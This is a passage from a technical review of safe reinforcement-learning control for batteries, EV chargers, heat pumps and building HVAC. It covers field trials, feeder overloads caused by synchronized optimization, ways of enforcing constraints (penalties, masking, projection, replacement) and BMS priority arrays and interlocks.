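The range of power a car charger can deliver can shrink from both ends. In Ruddick's trial, the charger could deliver up to 7.4 kW until the car reached 90% charge, and the limit then fell in a straight line to 1 kW at 100%. At 95%, a command of 7.4 kW would produce only 4.2 kW.

The minimum charging power rises too, because the car has to be ready when its owner leaves. Suppose a 60 kWh car is at 70% and must reach 90%. It needs 12 kWh, which takes about 1 hour 42 minutes at the full 7.4 kW with 95% efficiency. Ruddick adds a safety buffer that grows with the missing charge, here about 50 minutes. The controller can therefore set any power from 0 to 7.4 kW until about two and a half hours before departure, when the charger goes to full power regardless of the controller's command.

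For heat pumps, the feasible set can depend on past commands. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (Kaiser, Valverde and Hug, 2026) describes a controller that may block a heat pump but may not start one. The rules limit the length of each block and the total blocked time in any 24 hours, and require a recovery period between blocks. In a hypothetical case with a six-hour cap per 24 hours, a controller that has used five hours by noon can block for only one more hour until the morning's blocks fall outside the 24-hour window. With these rules, the controller needs no temperature sensors in the house, but it treats well-insulated and draughty homes alike unless someone adjusts the caps.

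A thermostat gives less precise control of power than a battery does. Raising the setpoint starts the heating only if the room is colder than the new target, so the same command may add several kilowatts in one house and none in another.

### Trials on real equipment

Ruddick's trial took place in Belgium between April and June 2024, in four replicas of a house's electrical system. Each had a real battery and solar panels, while electric heaters imitated the household's appliances and its car. Every 15 minutes, a controller set the power of the battery and the car charger. Four controllers rotated among the replicas for 48 usable days: fixed rules, a TreeC decision tree, model predictive control, and reinforcement learning.

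*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rules, the tree and predictive control cost within 0.6% of one another, and that reinforcement learning cost 25.5% more. The learned policy imported 992 kWh from the grid and exported 458 kWh, while the rules imported 595 kWh and exported 91 kWh. Some of this gap comes from exploration, because each policy had only 12 days in each house and was still learning. The paper cites a simulation in which a similar learner needed about two years to match predictive control, so the trial cannot show how a mature policy would perform.

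A safety layer checked every five seconds that the house would not exceed its 9.2 kilovolt-ampere (kVA) connection, and it could override any controller. The main breaker of one house blew anyway, because a breaker responds to current, which depends on apparent power, measured in kVA. The safety layer instead capped active power at 9.2 kilowatts (kW). The heaters' dimmers drew reactive power, which adds current without doing useful work, and this lowered the true limit on active power to about 8.7 kW. Another battery stopped responding when it was full, so the team first capped its charge at 95% and later switched it to self-consumption above that level.

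*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports a shorter test on an industrial energy system with storage, which also went worse than its simulation. In simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kWh. Over three days on the real system, operating costs were 8.6 cents per kWh with the learned controller and 8.3 with the rule-based one. The simulated saving did not carry over directly, though three days is too short to settle which controller is cheaper.

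### Safe commands that overload the grid together

Devices that each stay within their own limits can still overload the transformer they share. In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural German network with 99 customers and a 250 kVA transformer. About 30 customers had an 11 kW car charger and about 30 had an 8 kW heat pump. If all the chargers and heat pumps ran at once, they would draw roughly 570 kW.

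In one version, each device minimized its own electricity bill using the same prices. These are the results for a winter week, with voltage as a fraction of its nominal value and a lower limit of 0.90:

| How the devices ran | Peak transformer loading | Lowest voltage |
|---|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 38% | 1.01 |
| Cars start at random evening times | 79% | 0.98 |
| Cars start at 18:00 or on arrival | 138% | 0.95 |
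| Each device minimizes its own cost | 253% | 0.87 |
| One program minimizes total cost, with a transformer limit | 102% | 0.95 |
| One program minimizes the peak | 38% | 0.99 |

Selfish optimization did far worse than random timing because everyone chose the same cheap hours. The voltage fell below its limit at the far end of the longest cable, since the voltage drop along a cable grows with the current. A time-variable grid fee did not solve the problem. In 99 of 104 weeks, the peak moved to the hours with the reduced fee and kept at least 89.8% of its height.

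Hein and colleagues chose identical, oversized heat pumps to make synchronization likely, so 253% is a stress test rather than a forecast. They also cite a Dutch study of more than 1,200 public charging points in which price optimization raised the peak by at most 16%. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) criticizes simulations of this kind for holding wholesale prices fixed, when a large shift in demand towards a cheap hour should make that hour more expensive and spread the demand out. The objection is sound for real-time prices and large fleets. Price feedback offers less protection where a retailer publishes fixed off-peak hours, because the tariff does not change however many cars start charging at midnight.

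Devices can also synchronize without price signals. *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Bendtsen and Sridharan, 2013) describes how changing many thermostats at once aligns their on/off cycles, which makes total demand swing up and down afterwards. Learned controllers can synchronize in a similar way when they respond to voltage. According to *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025), when agents train separately and see only their own voltage, they all charge when it is high and discharge when it is low, and their combined response overcorrects.

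Even an emergency rule can synchronize a fleet. The storm override that Vemula and Gajula tested sets every battery in a county to charge as soon as an alert begins. They checked three days of battery operation on a model of a local network in Austin, but the model already had overloaded lines and voltage violations without any batteries. Their result therefore doesn't show that the network could carry the extra load.

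### Limits for a whole group

One remedy is to put the devices under a single controller that limits their total demand. Kaiser and colleagues tried this in a small community in the canton of Zurich, with 33 heat pumps and water heaters in 22 houses and up to two cars charging at once. The controller predicted the next 24 hours of demand that it could not influence, and chose when to block the heating devices and when to charge the cars. It used optimization rather than reinforcement learning.

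The pilot showed that the scheme worked technically but exposed weaknesses in its first version. Kaiser and colleagues then simulated an improved version, which achieved 43% of the peak reduction that perfect knowledge would allow in summer, and 28% in winter. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) reports on an older, longer American pilot, in which managed charging greatly reduced or eliminated the cars' contribution to the peak on most days over 15 months.

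A dynamic operating envelope limits only the total flow through a household's meter, so the household keeps control of its devices, which it would have to hand over under central control. *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks* (Mishra, 2026) describes the envelope as an import and export limit that the network operator calculates and changes over time. In the battery formulas above, the operator sets new values of $X$ and $M$ for each interval. If every customer stays inside the envelope and the operator's model of the network is right, the network stays within its own limits.

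The limits vary because a fixed limit has to be low enough for the worst hour of the year. If 99 customers shared Hein and colleagues' transformer equally, each would be limited to about 2.5 kW even when most of the capacity was idle, which is too little for one of their car chargers. A Queensland operator set a fixed limit of 5 kW on small customers' solar exports, according to *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Operating Envelopes-enabled Demand Response Scheme* (2023).

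Australian networks now offer variable export limits as an ordinary service. SA Power Networks trialled them from 2021 to 2023 and then made them a standard option (*About the Flexible Exports trial*). Powercor offers them from 1 July 2026 to customers who would otherwise have a limit of zero (*Flexible exports is coming*, 2026). These customers can export up to 10 kW most of the time, or less if their inverter is smaller, and Powercor reduces the limit when the network is congested.

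An envelope based only on physics can be unfair. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) reports that customers in electrically favourable places tend to receive larger export shares. Correcting this separately in each interval may not be enough, because batteries carry the effects of one interval into the next and the same customers can keep losing out. An envelope can also conflict with what a device's user needs. A car that must leave at seven may need more power at five than the envelope allows, and somebody has to decide in advance which requirement takes priority.

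### Benchmarks for storage and flexible demand

CityLearn, a widely used simulator for testing controllers on groups of buildings with batteries and heat storage, does much of the constraint handling itself. *CityLearn* (2020) explains that the simulator overrides a controller's commands when necessary, so that buildings always receive the heating and cooling they need. In *MERLIN* (2023), which models 17 buildings, the learned controller chooses how much energy each battery stores or releases, and a backup controller stops the battery from discharging more than its building needs. A good score therefore depends on both controllers, and a designer who moves the learned controller to a real building has to supply the backup controller as well.

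Ruddick reports that the winning entry in CityLearn's 2022 competition combined reinforcement learning with model predictive control, and that learning did well only in such hybrids. A controller that stays within a battery's limits may still not save money. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) simulated battery dispatch using a year of data from a Portuguese business. Dispatch with perfect foresight cut the electricity cost by 24.6%, while the learned policy cost €1,284 more than having no battery.

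Benchmarks that ignore how a device's limits change can make any controller look better than it is. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) simulated parked cars that support the local voltage. With unlimited access to the cars, a learned policy and a conventional rule each cut the hours of low voltage from 13 to 6. When the simulation accounted for the cars' charge limits and absences, the hours of low voltage stayed close to 13 under either controller.

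Results from a single training run may not show all the ways a learned controller can fail. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) compared five controllers over a simulated year and found that only two met their limits on both indoor comfort and car charging. One of the other three, a learned controller with a fixed penalty for violations, was trained five times with different random seeds. One run missed the car's charging target every day, and the other four broke the comfort limit.

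## Keeping the learned policy within its limits

The battery in the last section's example holds 15 kWh. If it discharged at more than 19 kW for the next quarter of an hour, it would fall below its owner's minimum of 10 kWh. An ordinary learning algorithm has no such limit built in, so when the price is high, a policy trained to earn money may output a discharge rate of 40 kW. The designer has to decide in advance how the system will handle that output.

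The simplest option is to send the command and subtract a penalty from the reward when it breaks a limit. Masking removes forbidden commands from a list before the policy chooses. Projection changes a forbidden command to the nearest allowed one, while replacement discards it and sends a command known to be safe. The software can also generate many candidate commands, filter out those that break a limit and pick from the rest.

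| Method | Sent to the battery | What the learner records |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 40 kW | 40 kW, with its revenue minus the penalty |
| Masking, on a list in steps of 10 kW | 10 kW at most | The command sent |
| Projection | 19 kW | 40 kW or 19 kW, depending on the design |
| Replacement | 0 kW, if idling is the safe command | 40 kW or 0 kW, depending on the design |
| Candidate filtering | The best candidate up to 19 kW | The command sent |

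With a penalty alone, the battery ends the quarter-hour at about 4.5 kWh, less than half the owner's minimum.

Researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since the 1990s. In 2015, García and Fernández divided methods for handling that risk into those that change what the learner optimizes and those that change how it explores. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) instead sorts methods by how strongly they guarantee safety. Some add soft constraints to the objective, which the learner can still break, especially early in training. Probabilistic methods estimate how likely a command is to be safe and are sometimes wrong. Hard guarantees hold during both training and operation, but they require prior knowledge of the system.

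Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers with hard guarantees and sorted them into action replacement, action projection and action masking. Only six of the papers dealt with power systems, and four of those used projection. Penalties belong in the soft-constraint group, while BCOOLER's filter is closest to the probabilistic group because it relies on a learned prediction.

### Penalties in the reward

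A penalty changes the reward to

$$r'_t = r_t - w\,v_t$$

where $v_t$ measures the violation and $w$ is a weight. In the example, $v_t$ is 21 kW. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) uses a battery penalty of this kind, based on how much power the simulator has to cut from an infeasible command.

The penalty weight determines whether the policy learns to respect the limit. If electricity sells for €0.30 per kWh, and ignoring what the stored energy would be worth later, the extra 21 kW earns about €1.58 in a quarter of an hour, or 7.5 cents per kilowatt. The policy still gains by breaking the limit if the penalty is 5 cents per kilowatt, but 10 cents is enough to stop it. If the price rises to €3 per kWh, the same violation earns €15.75 and is profitable again despite the 10-cent penalty. The break-even weight is the constraint's shadow price, the amount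 the controller would gain if the limit were one unit looser.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the weight in the simulated buildings of the Smart Buildings Challenge. It compares two versions of a predictive controller. One had to keep every zone inside its comfort band whenever its model found a way to do so, and the other was penalized for each degree outside the band. The score combines discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and lower is better.

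| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A weight of 10,000 was the best choice by a small margin on the training scenarios. On the unseen buildings it was 3.9% worse than the hard constraint, and in Phoenix it was 11.6% worse, because the shadow price of comfort varies with the building and the climate. A weight large enough for every building gives the same result as the constraint.

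Penalties work better than hard constraints when meeting a requirement means giving up something more valuable. When Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues rescored the same runs with comfort at a hundredth of its usual weight, the controller with the smallest penalty beat the one with the hard constraint by 28%. Penalties therefore suit preferences better than limits. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026), for example, enforces the battery's hard limits with a feasibility map and uses the reward only to rank the remaining commands, with penalties for high power, for drifting from a reference charge and for setting a new peak.

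Instead of choosing the weight by hand, a designer can let the training process adjust it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\bar v - v_{\max})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight, $\bar v$ is the average violation in the latest round of training, $v_{\max}$ is the highest average the designer tolerates, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises when $\bar v$ is above $v_{\max}$ and falls when it is below. This Lagrangian method controls only the average violation. A battery that stays within its limit for 99 steps and exceeds it by 21 kW on the hundredth has an average violation of 0.21 kW, which would be acceptable if $v_{\max}$ were 0.5 kW.

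At the Australian university described earlier, Musgrave and colleagues ranked the constraints on their chiller controller instead of weighing them against one another. In simplified form, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\,\text{penalty}_k & \text{if } k \text{ is the highest-ranked constraint broken} \\ \text{reward for low power use} & \text{if all the hard constraints hold} \end{cases}$$

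The hard constraints were that the chillers' output must match the demand for cooling and that the water must return at a temperature between 6.56 and 14°C. If the first ranks higher, and a command supplies too little cooling and lets the water return at 15°C, the policy receives only the penalty for the shortfall. Once it has learned to avoid the shortfall, it receives the penalty for the temperature. It can earn a positive reward only when both constraints hold, so saving power cannot make up for breaking a hard constraint in the same step. But training maximizes the total reward over many steps, so a policy could still break a constraint in one step to get larger rewards later.

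Musgrave and colleagues treated the remaining constraints as soft, including the rule that each running chiller must supply at least 20% of its capacity. The policy's breaches of this rule came when demand was below 300 kW. At 300 kW, one of the 1,700 kW chillers would run at 18% of its capacity, and the 710 kW chiller would run at 42%. If the smaller chiller was available, the plant could have met much of this demand without breaking the rule.

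No ranking or weight can guarantee that a policy never sends a forbidden command, because a penalty only lowers the reward for such commands. *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that penalties are hard to tune and can lead to catastrophic violations. Luo and colleagues decided against penalties for BCOOLER partly because they found it very hard to set specific values.

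### Masking forbidden commands

Masking works on a list of commands. Let $\varphi(s,a)$ be 1 if command $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and 0 if it is not. The mask sets the probability of every forbidden command to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

Suppose the unmasked policy has a 50% chance of discharging the battery at 40 kW, a 30% chance of discharging it at 10 kW, and a 20% chance of leaving it idle. The mask removes the 40 kW option, so the probabilities become 60% for 10 kW and 40% for idling. The battery could safely have delivered 19 kW, but the coarse list doesn't include that option.

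One mask can enforce several limits. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) simulates a 2.5-megawatt battery with 21 power levels. The mask keeps the charge between 2% and 98%, reduces the maximum power as the battery ages, and limits changes in power to 20% of the rating per hour. When the battery is idle and neither nearly full nor nearly empty, the controller can therefore choose from only five of the 21 levels.

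In algorithms such as DQN, the mask also has to apply during training. DQN estimates the value of a command by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best command in the next state. If that calculation includes forbidden commands, it may overvalue a nearly empty battery by counting a 50 kW discharge that the battery can't deliver. Krasowski and colleagues therefore also restrict the choice in the next state to allowed commands.

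For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the policy's full range to fit the allowed one, much like the scaling formula in *SafeOR-Gym*. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. With a full range from 50 kW of charging to 50 kW of discharging, the allowed range would have to run from 19 kW of charging to 19 kW of discharging. A request for 40 kW would become 15.2 kW, and a request for 10 kW, which was already allowed, would become 3.8 kW. The battery would also lose most of its charging power, although it has plenty of room to charge. The method is simple but works poorly for a battery that is nearly full or nearly empty.

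### Projection to the nearest allowed command

Projection lets the policy request anything and sends the closest command in the feasible set $F_t$:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a \in F_t} \lVert \hat a - a \rVert$$

For a single battery, this cuts 40 kW to 19 kW. With several devices, the software must also divide the correction among them. Suppose a house uses 1 kW and may import at most 9.2 kW, and the policy's action is to charge the car at 7.4 kW and the battery at 4 kW. The total is 3.2 kW too high. With the usual straight-line distance, the projection cuts each device by 1.6 kW, whether or not the car is needed soon.

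Ruddick and colleagues used projection to limit power through the grid connection in their Belgian trial. Their published formula measures only the combined change to the battery and the car charger, so it does not determine which one to adjust. If a request is extremely far from any feasible action, their software puts the battery in self-consumption mode. It then recalculates how fast the car may charge, because full charging power could still trip the main breaker.

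Projection tends to push equipment to the edge of its limits. A discharge of 19 kW leaves the battery at exactly 10 kWh, where it can't discharge further. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe requests in a row quickly left very few allowed actions. A control barrier function can slow the approach to a limit by making the allowed change depend on the remaining margin. A simple version might let the battery use half of its spare energy in each step. It could then discharge at 9.5 kW now and 4.75 kW in the next step, and it would never reach the minimum.

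If the limit applies to a later consequence of a command, such as a room's temperature, projection needs a model of the plant. In one approach, predictive control software accepts a command only if it can find later commands that keep the plant within its limits and bring it to a state that a known controller can maintain. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that met these conditions.

### Replacement and candidate filtering

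Replacement needs only one safe command for each state, which makes it the easiest method to build for continuous commands:

$$a_{\text{sent}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\psi$ may be a conventional controller, a fixed command such as idling, or a random choice among the allowed commands. With this approach, a request slightly over the limit can change the command completely. If the safe command is to idle, a request for 19 kW goes through but a request for 19.1 kW is replaced with idling. An early system by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) reduces this problem by letting the policy submit a ranked list of commands. The software sends the highest-ranked safe command, and chooses an allowed command at random only if none on the list is safe.

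*A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (2024) names two methods, SafeFallback and GiveSafe, that guarantee that hard constraints are met in systems combining several forms of energy. Krasowski and colleagues report that Ceusters and colleagues (2023) compared using a fixed safe command with using a random safe one. Both approaches initially performed better than an unprotected learner, and the fixed command performed better than the random one.

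BCOOLER has no policy network that produces a request, and instead chooses among the candidate commands described earlier. Ten neural networks with the same structure predict what each candidate would do to every sensor that has an observation constraint. The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order, so their predictions differ. BCOOLER keeps a candidate only if

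$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the ten networks, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Luo and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes, and the networks predict a maximum of 44.2°F on average. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the sum is 44.7 and the candidate passes. If it is 1.0, the sum is 45.2 and BCOOLER rejects the candidate. With $\alpha = 2$, it would reject both.

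If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a candidate that only just passed would exceed the limit about one time in six. But the standard deviation measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and ten networks trained on the same faulty data can all make the same wrong prediction.

After filtering, BCOOLER usually picks the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, counting uncertainty in that prediction against a candidate. In occasional exploratory steps, it counts this uncertainty in a candidate's favor, but it applies the limits just as cautiously.

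Dogoulis and Cordy's grid controller also uses predictions to shorten its list of actions, but it keeps a fixed number of the best-ranked ones. The list is therefore unlikely to be empty, but in a bad situation every action on it may leave a line overloaded. BCOOLER's cut-off instead excludes any action predicted to break a limit, which sometimes leaves none.

### When the executed command differs from the chosen one

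Projection and replacement can keep the battery safe but interfere with training. Suppose the most profitable discharge is 12 kW, because the price will be higher later in the evening, but the policy currently requests 40 kW. Projection turns requests for 20, 30 and 40 kW into 19 kW, so all three earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

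Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each request, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. Above 19 kW, an accurate critic is flat:

$$q(s,a) = q(s,19) \quad\text{for all } a > 19, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial a} = 0$$

Nothing in training then pushes the request down from 40 to 39 kW, so the policy can keep requesting 40 kW while the battery discharges at 19 kW instead of 12 kW.

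Some designers make the projection part of the policy, so that training takes the correction into account. By the chain rule, the effect of a policy parameter $\theta$ on the executed command is

$$\frac{d\tilde a}{d\theta} = \frac{d\tilde a}{da}\cdot\frac{da}{d\theta}$$

Above 19 kW, changing the request doesn't change the executed command, so the first factor is zero and the signal disappears again. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs can achieve the same best result. For some algorithms with random policies, such as A2C, even the training updates are identical. For policies that always give the same command in the same state, aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the policy. One reason is that a real critic is never perfectly accurate, so its estimates may not be flat.

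The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the correction:

$$h = w\,(a-\tilde a)^2$$

In the example, $h$ is $441w$ at a request of 40 kW, and it falls as the request approaches 19 kW. During training, this pushes the policy's requests back toward the allowed range, where the ordinary reward can guide them to 12 kW. The penalty here only helps training, since the projection still enforces the limit. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable remedies, placing the projection inside the policy could match or outperform the other design.

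The designer also has to choose what the learner records. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four possibilities, shown here for a request of 40 kW and a discharge of 19 kW:

| Record | Command | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 40 kW | What 19 kW earned |
| With penalty | 40 kW | What 19 kW earned, minus the penalty |
| Safe command | 19 kW | What 19 kW earned |
| Both | One entry for each command | With the penalty for 40 kW, without it for 19 kW |

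Recording 19 kW can distort learning in algorithms such as PPO, which are designed to learn from commands that came from the current policy. Algorithms that learn from any stored experience, such as DDPG, can use this record more safely. In tests with five algorithms on a simulated quadrotor, recording the request with a penalty gave the best results for both projection and replacement. Recording the safe command improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, probably because replacement moves the command further from the policy's request.

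Masking removes forbidden commands from the list before the policy chooses, so the command it chooses is the one executed. But the policy may never learn where the limits are, because it never has to avoid them.

### Comparisons on energy tasks

Chen, Kuo and Ou tested how much their battery policy depended on its mask. They trained PPO with five random seeds, then switched off parts of the protection without retraining the policy. The results below are averages per seed for New York prices from April to June 2020, with profit given per two-week window. All four versions kept a separate rule that discouraged trades with little expected profit.

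| Protection | Infeasible requests | Violations of the limit on power changes | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and projection | 0 | 0 | $18.04 |
| Mask only | 0 | 0 | $18.04 |
| Projection only | 2,259 | 0 | $17.28 |
| Neither | 2,257 | 23 | $14.31 |

Without the mask, about a third of the policy's requests were infeasible. Projection corrected them at a small cost in profit, and the version with no protection earned the least. In this test, enforcing the limits did not reduce profit. But the battery was almost idle, charging or discharging only about 2 megawatt-hours in two weeks, so the test is little evidence of how a battery in heavy use would perform. Chen, Kuo and Ou do not formally claim that the method is safe. Predictive control with the same price forecasts earned more, $22.94, but the gap was smaller than the variation between PPO's seeds.

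*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) found a similar dependence on a safety layer in a simulated power system with two batteries. The batteries had to hold enough energy for the system to run if it lost its connection to the main grid. A learner that was only penalized for breaking this requirement still broke it after its reward had stopped improving. A learner with a safety layer always met the requirement and earned a higher reward, partly because it avoided the penalties. When the researchers removed the part of the layer that enforced the requirement, the trained policy broke it too. An owner therefore can't safely remove the safety layer after training.

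The evidence for projection is less favourable over longer training. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues trained PPO to control airflow and reheating in the Smart Buildings Challenge with a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian penalty or projection, then tested the policies on four scenarios not used in training. The projected policy met the comfort requirement from the start and performed best early on, but it got worse with more training, up to 3 million steps, and the Lagrangian policy overtook it. The policy with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the requirement. The longest comparison had only two runs per method. Action aliasing could explain the projected policy's decline, since the learner was not penalised when projection corrected its actions, but the experiment did not test this.

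The home-energy study in the last section also found a fixed penalty unreliable, so the evidence against fixed penalties is fairly consistent. The evidence for choosing among the stronger methods is weaker. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement did best on average, and they advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable model, because small numerical errors could leave the projection without a solution. But they tested a pendulum and a quadrotor, whereas battery and grid-connection limits are often simple inequalities, which make projection much easier.

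### What the guarantees assume

A guarantee covers only the constraints that someone has specified correctly. In the Belgian trial, the safety layer enforced a limit on the wrong kind of power, and a breaker blew.

The model also has to be accurate. The 19 kW limit assumes that 95% of the released energy reaches the building. If an old battery delivers only 85%, discharging at 19 kW takes 5.6 kWh and leaves 9.4 kWh, below the minimum. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover everything the real system might do, including disturbances. If the efficiency could be anywhere between 85% and 95%, the safe limit is 17 kW, although a battery in good condition could safely deliver 2 kW more. Covering more uncertainty therefore rules out a larger number of useful commands.

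Sensor errors have the same effect. If the sensor reads 15 kWh but the battery holds 13, the correct limit is 11.4 kW. The software can't detect the difference from the reported value, so it has to allow for the sensor's largest likely error.

Luo and colleagues describe a chiller plant where the supply water limit was 45°F, measured by a sensor in the common pipe. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to make the common sensor read 45°F. They treat this as a useful correction for poor calibration, which it was if the common sensor was accurate. But if the common sensor read low, the water was too warm even though every recorded value met the limit.

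Finally, the feasible set must never become empty, so checking only the next step is not enough. Suppose that in the following quarter-hour the building will need 8 kW more than its grid connection can supply, and the battery must provide the difference. If the battery discharges at 19 kW now, it will already be down to the owner's reserve by then, and no command will satisfy both the connection limit and the reserve. To leave a safe command available, the battery can discharge at no more than 11 kW now. The guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues describe requires the system to start in a safe state and every accepted command to lead to a state where at least one safe command remains.

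If no permitted command is left despite these precautions, the software needs a fallback rule. BCOOLER gives control back to the conventional rules. In Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues' study, the controller with the hard comfort constraint picks the command with the smallest violation and only then considers cost. For the battery, somebody must decide beforehand whether to use some of the owner's reserve or exceed the grid connection's limit.

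## Checks outside the learned controller

The protections in the last section run in the same software as the learned policy, or alongside it, so a crash, a faulty update or a lost connection can disable both at once. Owners therefore also need checks in the systems that receive the commands: the BMS, the machines' own controllers and the electrical wiring.

### The path of a command

Suppose the learned controller for the classroom air handler commands the supply fan to run at 60% of full speed. That command must pass up to five checks before it reaches the motor.

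| Check | What it tests | What happens to a command that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Write permission | May this software write to this point now? | The software gets an error |
| Range check in the BMS | Is the value within the stored limits? | The BMS rejects it or cuts it to the limit |
| Command priority | Is a more important command active? | The BMS stores the command but does not use it |
| Equipment mode | Does the machine accept outside commands? | The machine uses its own value |
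| Interlock or protective relay | Is the physical condition safe? | A switch stops the machine or opens a breaker |

VOLTTRON is an open-source platform for programs that control building equipment. According to its *Actuator Agent*, a program can reserve a device for a block of time, and any other program that tries to write to it gets an error. No other program can interrupt a high-priority reservation. A "low preempt" reservation gives way to a high-priority one after a grace period of 60 seconds, so it suits a learned controller better. By default, any program may write to an unreserved device, so an owner who wants strict permissions has to change that setting.

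A range check compares the commanded value with limits stored in the BMS. If the fan may run between 20% and 80% and the software sends 95%, the BMS can either reject the command and leave the fan at its previous speed or reduce the value to 80%. In VOLTTRON, most invalid values cause an error, but some device drivers set a different value and return it. The learned controller should record the returned value. Otherwise it will learn to associate a speed of 95% with the effects of running the fan at 80%.

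The machine may also not act on the command. ManualsLib's *Priority assignment*, part of a chiller manual, describes a chiller that follows network commands only when its operating type is "Network". In "Local" or "Remote", the chiller's own controller sets the value. The chiller has one point for the requested value and another for the value in use. Software that reads back only the requested value will not detect that a technician has switched the chiller to "Local".

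### The BACnet priority array

Several people and programs may send commands to the same fan. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician. BACnet, a communication standard for building automation, resolves conflicts between their commands with a priority array of 16 slots for each commandable point. Each person or program writes a value to the slot for its own priority level, and the point takes the value from the filled slot with the lowest number. If all the slots are empty, the point uses a stored default.

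Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?* lists five priority levels with fixed uses: level 1 for manual life-safety commands, level 2 for automatic life-safety commands, level 5 for critical equipment control, level 6 for minimum on and off times, and level 8 for a human operator. Developers usually choose the level for everything else.

In this example with invented values, the learned controller writes the supply fan command at level 10, and the building's ordinary schedule writes it at level 16. During a fire alarm, the smoke-control system stops the fan to keep it from spreading smoke.

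| Level and writer | Before the alarm | During the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, smoke control | Empty | 0% | Empty |
| 8, operator | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| 10, learned controller | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 16, schedule | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Fan speed** | **60%** | **0%** | **60%** |

The learned controller can keep sending 60% every five minutes during the alarm, but it writes only to slot 10. Smoke control overrides that slot, even if the learned controller can't detect the fire and doesn't stop sending commands. When smoke control releases its slot, the fan immediately returns to 60%. An operator who wants to inspect the building first can write 0% to slot 8, which keeps the fan off until someone releases that command.

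If the installer chose level 7, the learned controller would override the human operator. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes a system where a user's privileges determine which levels that user can write or release, so an owner could give the learned controller an account with no access to levels 1 to 8. The controller should also have its own level. According to *Priority Mapping*, a help page for a building control system, an application can take over a point if it has the same priority as the current command. Two programs that share level 10 could therefore keep overwriting each other.

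Some BACnet points have no priority array. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that output points, such as a fan speed or a valve position, always have one, while the manufacturer decides whether "value" points do. Without an array, the latest write replaces the previous one.

This gap matters because BMS programmers often store setpoints as value points, and setpoints are what learned controllers most often adjust. Suppose an operator sees that the classrooms are hot and lowers the supply-air setpoint from 17°C to 13°C by hand. If the point has no priority array, the learned controller can change it back to 17°C within five minutes. An installer can check beforehand whether the point has the properties Priority_Array and Relinquish_Default.

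### Interlocks and protective relays

An interlock blocks an unsafe equipment state whatever command arrives. In an air handler, a low-temperature switch can stop the fan before cold air freezes the water in a coil, and a pressure switch can stop the fan before pressure behind closed dampers damages the duct. In a chiller, a flow switch can stop the compressor when no water is flowing. If such a switch is part of the motor's control circuit, an unsafe condition opens the circuit and no network message can close it.

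Other interlocks are programs and depend on the priority array, whose levels manufacturers use differently. The automation company Beckhoff presets personal safety at level 1 and plant safety at level 3, while the standard table puts critical equipment control at level 5. Beckhoff's plant-safety commands would override a learned controller at level 4, but that controller would override equipment protection at level 5.

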